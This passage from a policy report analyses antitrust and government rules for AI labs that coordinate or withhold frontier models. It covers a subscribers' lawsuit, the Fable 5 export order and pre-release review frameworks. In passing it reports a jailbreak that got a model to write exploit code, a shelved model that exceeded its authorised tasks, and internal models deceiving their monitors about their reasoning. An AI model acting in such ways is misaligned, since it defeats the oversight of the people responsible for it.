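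Labs have a better argument if their agreement improves what they sell. Suppose hospitals won't buy AI agents until several labs use the same test of whether an agent follows its instructions. Agreeing on the test could increase sales, and a court can count that as a benefit to competition. But one specialist quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) argues that, because of the engineers' case, courts may be unable to give any weight to preventing a disaster that would mostly hurt people who aren't customers. If that's right, a court might have to disregard the labs' best reason for withholding a dangerous model.

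### Findings, tests and release dates

If OpenAI discovered that a certain kind of message makes AI models ignore their instructions, it could probably warn Anthropic and Google lawfully. The warning would resemble sharing information about cyberattacks, which the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) addressed in a 2014 policy statement. According to an analysis on Mondaq, a site that carries lawyers' commentary, the agencies thought that exchanging technical details such as threat signatures and defensive measures was unlikely to harm competition. OpenAI would take a much bigger legal risk if it also told its rivals that it was postponing its next model until March, because they could use that information to plan their own releases.

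Agreeing on a test before release is riskier, though the labs could probably design a lawful version. They could ask a standards organisation to write the test, let any developer use it, and leave each lab to decide how to respond to a bad result. One of the Chamber's specialists favours this approach. Another warns that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. In 1980, for example, makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, packed a meeting of a fire-safety association to keep a rival's plastic conduit out of the association's code. The Supreme Court later refused to exempt them from antitrust liability.

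The labs' test would be legally riskier if they promised each other not to sell any model that failed it. If they also set the pass mark too high for any of their next models, they would in effect have agreed to withhold those models.

An agreement on release dates carries the greatest legal risk. If two labs agree not to release before 1 March, their customers lose the benefit of the labs competing to release first. The labs could try to defend the date as the time needed for a joint safety project, but they would have to explain why they couldn't do the project while each choosing its own date. Each lab can lawfully choose 1 March by itself, even if it does so partly because it expects its rival to wait too.

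### The subscribers' lawsuit

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok have already sued over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. They filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* in a federal court in Northern California on 18 September 2026, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). They want the court to prohibit the alleged agreement and award triple damages, and they hope to represent paying subscribers across the country.

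The subscribers say that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have required, which made subscriptions less valuable. Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that they place most of the coordination on 12 September. Amodei published his call for pacing that day, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that the subscribers say the coordination began with the labs' joint statement in July.

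The plaintiffs allege that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Their complaint contains no internal documents, confidential witnesses or minutes of meetings. They also argue that the companies knew they were coordinating and went ahead anyway, and they cite the labs' own legal caution as evidence. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a waiver from the government. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption, and the next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that it had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

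Most of these statements seem to be weak evidence of an agreement. Several executives said the industry should slow down, but none publicly promised to train a particular model later or sell it on a particular date. Altman did promise to match Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators, but Holland & Knight points out that a lab can admit evaluators without coordinating with competitors. Lehane's remark may be more useful to the plaintiffs because it describes direct contact between the companies. If the plaintiffs obtain internal documents, they may learn whether those weeks of work concerned safety techniques or the speed of development.

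The plaintiffs object to the companies settling safety concerns privately. In a passage quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, they argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", which is close to what the Supreme Court told the engineers. They don't claim that the safety fears are fake, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that they don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation.

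The subscribers would also have to show that an agreement made their subscriptions worse. That could be difficult, because OpenAI and Google both put new models on general sale in the two months after the suit began. But if, hypothetically, ten million subscribers each lost just $2 a month for six months, the damages would be $120 million, or $360 million after tripling. A lab might therefore avoid a joint arrangement even if it thought a court would probably allow it. A court can also make one member of a conspiracy pay the whole sum, which is a particular danger for a small lab.

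By November the court was still dealing with procedure. SpaceXAI asked to separate itself from the case and tried to invoke arbitration, which the subscribers opposed on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). On 16 November the judge refused to separate SpaceXAI from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). We can't infer from that decision whether the judge thinks the companies made an unlawful agreement.

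Later that month, several nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to block further development of the most advanced models under California law, which would go much further than slowing down, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. If the nonprofits won, the companies would be stopping under a court order, so their subscribers would find it much harder to call the halt a private agreement.

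### Whether the labs need an exemption

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Amodei's published request covered only certain safety conversations. The argument for an exemption is that labs can't safely discuss the most useful kinds of restraint while any customer might sue them for it. They may also avoid lawful cooperation because they don't know what a court would allow.

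Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, suspects that the labs want to protect themselves from competition. He said in September that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Regulation can make it expensive for new companies to enter the industry, and an exemption could then let existing ones compete less with each other. Ferguson also doubted that companies asking for both were sincere about safety, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

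Ferguson has a point about labs seeking both regulation and an exemption, but they could have a better reason for wanting both. Regulation takes time, and labs that fear a danger within months may want permission to cooperate until the rules are in place. Congress could meet part of his objection by making an exemption expire after a year or two, or by requiring a public official to approve each agreement.

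Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, was more welcoming. He said any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting", and he mentioned the 2014 cybersecurity statement as a possible model. The department was reportedly considering new guidance on AI safety. But Woodward did not promise to approve a joint slowdown.

Two antitrust enforcers from the previous administration think existing law is enough. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Antitrust Division, says that companies don't have to coordinate to make their products safe and that legitimate safety cooperation is already legal. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC, says existing laws also cover dangerous, unvetted or defective products. On this view, a lab that thinks its model is dangerous should keep it off the market, and the authorities should deal with any rival that sells something just as dangerous.

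Kanter's argument that the law already permits legitimate safety work works well for sharing a security flaw or designing a test. It doesn't help a lab that would withhold its model only if its rivals withheld theirs, even though the case for joint withholding is strongest there. Kanter doesn't claim that the law lets labs agree on how long customers must wait. To make that agreement, the labs would need either an exemption or a government rule that applied to all of them.

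Most of the specialists the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted wanted agency guidance rather than an antitrust exemption. Several doubted Congress would write a good exemption, and one noted that agencies can amend or withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can change a law. The Chamber is a business lobby and chose its own panel, so we can't infer from their answers how antitrust lawyers in general would divide. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks the labs have more room for joint safety work than people arguing over a waiver suggest.

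### Partial protection under existing law

The labs could use the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which protects some joint ventures between competitors. Under the act, courts must judge a qualifying venture by the rule of reason rather than condemn it outright. If the labs notify the Justice Department and the FTC of the venture within 90 days, anyone who later sues over the activities they disclosed can usually recover only actual damages, not triple that amount.

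The act's protection could help Anthropic and OpenAI if they set up a joint laboratory to study how to monitor AI agents, but it would do little for joint withholding. The act doesn't generally cover agreements about how a venture's members market or distribute their own products, or limits on selling products that the venture didn't develop. A research venture therefore can't protect a side agreement to keep ChatGPT's next model off the market. Holland & Knight describes the act's protection as partial and thinks this makes government engagement important.

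The labs could also ask the Justice Department for a business-review letter. They would describe their plan in writing, and the department would say whether it currently intended to challenge it. The FTC's advisory opinions serve a similar purpose. A favourable answer wouldn't prevent customers or state governments from suing, although, according to Mondaq, a court might find the agency's reasoning persuasive.

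| Protection | Could it cover joint withholding? | Could customers still sue? |
|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | Only as far as the agencies' own enforcement is concerned | Yes |
| Business-review letter | Only if the department accepts the specific plan | Yes |
| Research and production act | No, apart from products of the joint venture | Yes, usually for actual damages only |
| New exemption from Congress | Yes, if Congress writes it that way | Only over conduct outside the exemption |

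One of the Chamber's contributors asked for prompt replies to such requests. Speed matters more to AI labs than to most companies. If a review takes six months, a lab with a three-month lead may have lost it before finding out whether it can discuss the model with its rivals. The labs would do better to request approval for a general procedure than for an agreement about one model. Even an exemption from Congress would apply only to American law, so labs that sell in Europe would also have to satisfy regulators there.

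### What the other labs would notice

Suppose Congress lets the labs agree to withhold all models above a certain level of capability. If one lab breaks the agreement with a general release, its rivals will know at once. They can buy access to the model and test it the same day, then release their own.

A lab can cheat less openly by selling access to a few favoured customers under a confidentiality agreement. This could be worth a lot to a lab that depends on a few large customers, as Anthropic does. If the labs' agreement to withhold made an exception for vetted defenders, such sales would be harder to spot. Anthropic's programme for Mythos grew to more than 200 organisations, and a rival couldn't easily tell how many of them were using the model for ordinary work.

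A lab could also get around an agreement by selling a slightly modified version of the withheld model under a new name, or by distilling it into a smaller one. To prevent this, the labs would have to define what they were withholding by its abilities, and they could easily disagree about the definition. For example, Claude Fable 5, with its safeguards, would probably break a rule against selling any model as capable as Mythos Preview, but comply with a rule against selling that model's hacking abilities.

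Internal use of a model is the hardest kind for rivals to see. If an agreement limits it, they can't check whether a lab is complying by looking at what the lab sells.

Whether an agreement lasts can depend on how quickly rivals discover a breach. In the earlier repeated game, a lab gets 6 instead of 4 in each round that it cheats unnoticed. The table uses the same discount factor of 0.9 and shows the value of cheating when the other lab takes longer to find out.

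| Rounds of cheating before the rival responds | Value of cheating | Value of keeping the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.0 | 40 |
| 2 | 35.7 | 40 |
| 3 | 38.1 | 40 |
| 4 | 40.3 | 40 |

If each round lasts three months, the agreement looks fairly robust, because a lab gains by cheating only if it can hide the breach for about a year. But if there is also a 20% chance after every round that the race ends, a lab gains by cheating if it can hide the breach for just two rounds, or six months. A lab that sells secretly would probably earn less than 6, because it can't advertise, so secret cheating would be less attractive than it appears in the table.

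### Punishing a lab that breaks the agreement

In the game, the other lab punishes cheating by releasing its own model. A real lab might not want to do this if it withheld the model because it was dangerous. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model went beyond its authorised tasks, and releasing it to punish Google would have given OpenAI's own customers a model that did this. Rivals that know this may not take the threat seriously.

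Each lab could instead leave a deposit with a neutral party and lose it for breaking the agreement. If a lab can make an extra $2 billion by selling secretly and thinks it has a 50% chance of being caught, the deposit has to be more than $4 billion to deter it, since the lab would keep the $2 billion either way and lose the deposit half the time. If the chance of being caught is only 20%, the deposit has to be more than $10 billion, which a smaller lab probably couldn't afford.

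A deposit would also be a serious problem in court unless the government had approved the agreement. If competitors exchange release plans, monitor each other and collect fines for early sales, a plaintiff can use those actions as excellent evidence of an agreement. Labs that want to avoid creating such evidence can make vague public statements instead, but those give each lab little assurance that the others will hold back.

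### Labs that never join

An agreement between four labs doesn't bind a fifth, such as Meta, which could take their customers without breaking any promise. The subscribers didn't name Meta in their suit, and its chief executive sees no need for an industry-wide slowdown.

Chinese labs would have even less reason to join an agreement whose supporters want to preserve America's lead. *China Daily*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposed arrangement a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", according to Tom's Hardware. Members could invite Chinese companies, but would then need a way to check what those companies were doing in China.

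The members could protect themselves with a clause that lets them all release as soon as an outsider sells a comparable model. This would make joining less risky, but the agreement would keep a model off the market only until an outsider matched it.

Outsiders also affect the legal case. If a court applies the rule of reason instead of condemning the agreement outright, it may find that the agreement does little harm when customers can soon buy an equally good model from Meta or a Chinese developer. The members would lose this defence if they tried to stop outsiders from competing, for example by jointly pressing chip suppliers not to serve them. So an agreement is easier to defend if it leaves outsiders alone, but it then does the least to keep powerful models off the market.

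### What embedded evaluators could check

Outside evaluators with employee-level access could find many breaches that rivals would miss. They could compare a lab's list of trained models with its computing records, which would make it harder to hide a training run. They could check which customer accounts had used the withheld model, and test whether a product on sale was using it under another name. If the agreement limited internal use, they could examine how much of the lab's research used the model.

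Some breaches would still be difficult to find. A lab could run a copy in a data centre the evaluators didn't know about, or let a partner's staff use the model through its own employees. Evaluators also need time. METR took sixteen weeks to publish its review of the models Anthropic had in July, and a lab could secretly sell a lot in that time. Evaluators could respond faster if they only had to report whether a particular model was in use, since that takes much less analysis than judging its dangers.

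If the same evaluator worked inside several labs and told each of them how good the others' unreleased models were, it would be pooling the kind of private information that has caused trouble in the pricing cases. It could instead report only whether each lab had kept the agreement. That might be enough to trigger a penalty, but a lab accused of cheating would want to see the evidence, and if the accusation failed, its rivals would want to know why.

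Embedded evaluators would also lack the legal powers of bank supervisors, who can demand records and punish a bank that hides them. An invited evaluator can resign or publish a complaint, but the lab can also end the invitation. If it did, rivals would notice and might reasonably suspect cheating, but they still wouldn't know which model the lab was selling or to whom.

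## What governments can require

Unlike an invited evaluator, a government can forbid a lab from selling a model and punish the lab if it does. It can also hold the lab's competitors to the same rule, so they can't take its customers while it waits. In June 2026 the US government delayed new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, but it dealt with them separately and on different terms.

### One rule for all labs, or an order to one

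In the earlier example of a $5 billion model, a three-month delay could turn a lab's profit into a loss if its rival kept to schedule, but would only postpone the profit if the rival was late too. So a government that delays both labs removes most of the cost of waiting, and neither lab has to trust the other or risk an antitrust suit by making an agreement. If the government delays only one lab, that lab bears the whole cost, and its rival has three months to win over its customers.

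A uniform rule can also preserve the leader's advantage. Suppose every new model has to wait 30 days for a government test. If lab A finishes its model on 1 March and lab B finishes an equally good one on 1 May, they release on 31 March and 31 May, and A still has the market to itself for two months. But if officials take 60 days to test A's model and 30 to test B's, A has only one month. Labs that are weeks apart would care a great deal about how fast the government tests models and whether it tests every lab's models equally fast.

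### The order against Fable 5

Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale on 9 June. Three days later, it received an export-control order covering Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards that a few security partners were using. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for every customer. Its older models stayed on sale. The order was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

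The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same exploit.

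Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the danger. The company thought a narrow jailbreak was a poor reason to recall a product available to hundreds of millions of people, and warned that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

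Anthropic was defending its own product, so its account may be biased. But anyone with access to GPT-5.5 could test the claim about that model, so a false claim would have been risky. If Anthropic was right, the government took Fable 5 off the market for something OpenAI's customers could still do.

On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 back to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. Fortune (2026) noted that the department's letter mentioned no change for Fable 5. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that the controls on Fable 5 ended on 30 June, 18 days after Anthropic withdrew it, and customers got it back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though the filter also blocked more coding requests that were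 harmless.

The department dropped its restrictions after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic has promised to let officials test its most advanced models and their safeguards before a broad release, to report serious jailbreaks quickly and to provide computing power for government research. The company, which had just spent 18 days under an order that applied to no other developer, also asked for regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers.

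### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June in three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna. At the government's request, it first released them only to a small group of partners and told the government who the partners were. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, the group had around 20 organisations, and the government had approved all of them. The government had not ordered OpenAI to do this, but OpenAI had just seen how an order affected Anthropic.

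OpenAI objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) to making this kind of process the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from customers, cyber defenders and foreign partners. The company went along with the request because it thought this was the quickest way to a broader release. Altman had a narrower objection. He said that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but that he didn't like "the government picking the customers", according to the Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*. OpenAI began the general release on 9 July, after the administration approved it, according to Quartz (2026).

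The restriction also covered the two cheaper versions. OpenAI described one of them, Terra, as competitive with GPT-5.5 at half the price, so for 13 days most customers had to keep paying GPT-5.5's price for similar ability.

The two delays overlapped for only a few days:

| 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | On general sale | Not yet announced |
| 12–25 June | Off for all customers | Not yet announced |
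| 26–30 June | Off for all customers | About 20 approved organisations |
| 1–8 July | On general sale | About 20 approved organisations |
| From 9 July | On general sale | On general sale |

In the second half of June, OpenAI could sell its best released model, GPT-5.5, while Anthropic couldn't sell Fable 5. In the first eight days of July, Anthropic had its newest model on sale and OpenAI didn't. Each lab therefore had a brief advantage while the government held back its competitor.

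### Whether customers moved

Neither company has published figures on customers it lost because of these delays. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review advised businesses to find any software that sent requests to Fable 5 and consider disabling it or rerouting the requests. The easiest replacement for many businesses was probably Claude Opus 4.8, so Anthropic didn't necessarily lose the customers that rerouted.

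Anthropic's quarterly results are weak evidence of how the order affected its business, because Fable 5 was on general sale for only about three days of the quarter that included the order. Some customers may have grown wary of relying on a model that had become unavailable on a Friday evening, but the weaker products Zvi described could by themselves explain the slower growth that summer.

One complaint Zvi mentioned was about Fable's data-retention terms, which were a safety measure. Anthropic stores customers' data for 30 days to detect and study jailbreaks, and it admitted that this carried "real costs for us with customers". A lab that adopts a safeguard alone can lose business, much as a lab that delays a release alone can, and a rule that applied to all labs would help in both cases.

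### The 30-day framework

The US government was already designing a more regular process when it acted against Fable 5. An early draft included a mandatory 90-day review before release. Trump rejected it on 21 May, worried that it "could dull America's edge on AI technology", according to The Next Web. On 2 June he signed a weaker version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which relies on voluntary cooperation.

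Under this executive order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

The 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If the partners have it to themselves for two weeks, the general release comes up to six weeks after the government first gets access. This doesn't have to delay the release by six weeks, because labs usually spend months testing a model anyway and officials can work at the same time. The framework delays sales only if the government starts late or wants more time than the lab's own tests take.

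The order's framework section does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. This didn't necessarily breach the order, because the limit applies only to that section and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers. A lab that declines to take part therefore can't be sure that officials won't intervene, which makes the framework less voluntary than its wording suggests.

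The White House had finalised the framework by early August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*) but had still not published it more than a month later (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). On 13 October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and noted that the public still didn't know which models it covered or who had access to the framework. A lab might accept a delay if it knew its rivals faced the same one, but a secret framework gives it little assurance of that.

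A bill in Congress comes closer to a rule for everyone. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the bill would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before releasing them. The NSA would have 30 days to examine whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and could take another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model, but could release it without waiting if the government missed its deadline.

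That deadline protects labs from an official who never replies, but it doesn't limit how long a lab might need to satisfy a difficult recommendation. The bill had only reached committee in November.

### Rules for models that nobody releases

The executive order's 30 days and the bill's review both depend on a planned release. A lab can consult the government about a model still in development, but if it never plans to release the model, there is no release date to count back from.

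The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, has a similar gap. Its duties for general-purpose models fall on companies that put those models on the European market. A recital, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the Act, treats a model as being on the market if the company sells a product built on it. A lab couldn't avoid the duties by selling only a proof-checking service and keeping the model behind it private. But the same recital exempts models used only for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights.

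The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A lab that used its best model only for research would probably have no duties under the Act for that model. But the recital would allow a regulator to argue that research on the next commercial model is essential to the lab's products.

California went further in 2025 with SB 53. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks that covers risks from internal use, including a model evading human oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of these internal risks, normally every three months. But a lab doesn't need the state's permission to use a model internally, and it has to publish a report on a model only when it makes that model available to others. The largest fine is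 $1 million per violation, which is about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate.

New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's law. It too will require large developers to address internal use in their frameworks. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, whereas California generally allows 15 days.

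Federal agencies have also begun to give advice about unreleased models. On 16 October three of them published ten practices for handling incidents while developers train and test AI agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes one agency as saying the advice is meant particularly for agents that developers haven't yet deployed and "other high-risk, non-public systems". ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) The agencies want developers to limit what agents can reach, bring in independent auditors, and start or resume training only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk.

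According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026), the agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions nobody told it to take, compromising the operator's limits or oversight. The break-in at Hugging Face would presumably qualify. Developers can report such incidents and near misses to the government, but they don't have to.

The export-control order restricted internal use more directly than any of these measures, because it cut off Anthropic's foreign employees from the model. But it applied by nationality, so their American colleagues could have used it for the same work.

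### How a release rule can reward withholding

In the two-lab game, a rule that applies only at release can lead labs to withhold models they would otherwise release. Suppose each lab gains a private benefit of 1.5 from withholding. This is less than 2, so both labs still do better by releasing. Then suppose the government requires a review before release, and the delay and staff time lower a releasing lab's payoff by 1 point. The table gives A's payoffs.

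| Rule | B withholds, A withholds | B withholds, A releases | B releases, A withholds | B releases, A releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 5.5 | 6 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Review before release only | 5.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Review before any use | 4.5 | 5 | 1.5 | 2 |

If the government reviews models only before release, lab A does better by withholding its model, whatever lab B does. Lab B is in the same position, so both labs keep their models for internal use and the government reviews neither. If the government instead reviews models before any use, including internal use, lab A has to go through review whether or not it releases its model, so it goes back to releasing.

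Whether this matters depends on which danger officials have in mind. If they are mainly worried about criminals using the model, they may be content for it to stay inside the lab. But if they are worried about what the model might do by itself, the rule has encouraged labs to keep it where staff still use it and outsiders can't examine it.

The effect is probably small for a 30-day review that overlaps with a lab's own testing, but it would be larger for a review that could block a release indefinitely. Requiring a review before any use has a drawback, because researchers often have to use a model to find its flaws. Lawmakers could allow testing in a closed environment first and require the review before the lab starts using the model for ordinary work.

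### Requiring labs to show what they have

Governments could instead make labs reveal more about the models they keep to themselves. AI Frontiers argued in 2025 that the United States should require labs to disclose their most capable internal systems, how they use them and how they protect them. It also called for government testing to begin earlier in development. It argued that AI developers should have to follow safety rules even if they sell nothing to the public, as laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens already must.

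The case for disclosure has grown stronger since then. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that in November, Axios' sources said the most advanced internal models gave deceptive explanations of their reasoning to satisfy the people monitoring them. A lab under pressure to move quickly may be slow to look for such faults in a model that does useful work.

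Disclosure could also make restraint easier. Anthropic's promise to pause when it is far enough ahead depends on evidence about its competitors, which it mostly can't get. A regulator that received confidential reports from every lab could tell Anthropic whether a rival had a comparable model, without revealing how the rival had built it. But that information might also encourage a race, since a lab that learns a rival is close behind may cut its testing short.

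The main objection to requiring reports on internal models is that the information could leak. A detailed report would be valuable to competitors and foreign governments, and more people would have to handle it. A lab can reduce this risk by reporting privately to officials, but then the public has to trust that the officials understand the reports and will act on them.

Government testing would require a good deal of trust in the United States. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) describes a federal testing centre with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, and critics feared political pressure could alter or mute their findings. Others hoped being closer to the president would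 bring the centre more money. Private evaluators could do some of the work, but Gottheimer doubts they have the capacity or security clearances to replace government reviewers.

A government could go further and require labs to give outsiders access to an internal model. Evaluators might find faults that the lab had missed, and cyber defenders would get a head start. But each additional user gives thieves and distillers another way to copy the model.

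Requiring labs to give a few evaluators access to a model seems easier to justify than requiring labs to sell it. If the government had forced OpenAI to sell every finished model, the company couldn't have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra when it found that the model went beyond its instructions. Evaluators could have examined the model in OpenAI's offices without any customers using it.

### What foreign and open models can supply

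A rule that binds every American lab still leaves customers free to buy elsewhere. Epoch AI estimates that open models are about four months behind closed ones, which gives a rough idea of how long such a rule could keep a capability off the market. If the government stopped American labs from releasing a new level of capability in April, customers could get it from an open model in about August. A 30-day review would take up about a quarter of that period, and a 60-day review about half.

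The four-month estimate could be too short. Epoch AI made it while American labs were releasing their models, and developers of open models may have caught up partly by distilling those releases. If the American labs released nothing above a certain level, anyone trying to reach that level would have to do more of the work alone. The figure is also an average, and open models may be further behind in some abilities than in others.

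If Anthropic's tests were right, people could already use Kimi K2.7, a foreign model, to reproduce everything in Amazon's report before the government restricted Fable 5. The report covered only a few simple vulnerabilities, so this doesn't mean Kimi was as good as Fable 5 in general. But the order kept Fable 5 from customers who wanted it for ordinary work, and it may not have kept that particular ability from attackers.

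Because the order was aimed at foreigners, it also made American AI look less reliable to customers abroad. A company in Paris or Singapore that depended on Fable 5 had reason to keep a Chinese or European model ready in case of another order. Ball had warned that American labs were building their data centres to serve the whole world, and a government that repeatedly cut off foreign customers would give foreign labs the revenue to improve.

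The United States could restrict foreign models as well, but so far it has mainly considered restricting the government's own use of them. A bill introduced on 1 October would ban Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them, according to MeriTalk. The bill wouldn't stop private companies from using the models.

Even a wider ban would be hard to enforce once people had downloaded the weights. Anthropic could turn off Fable 5 for every customer because the model ran on computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled. Neither a developer nor a government can turn off every copy of an open model on other people's machines.
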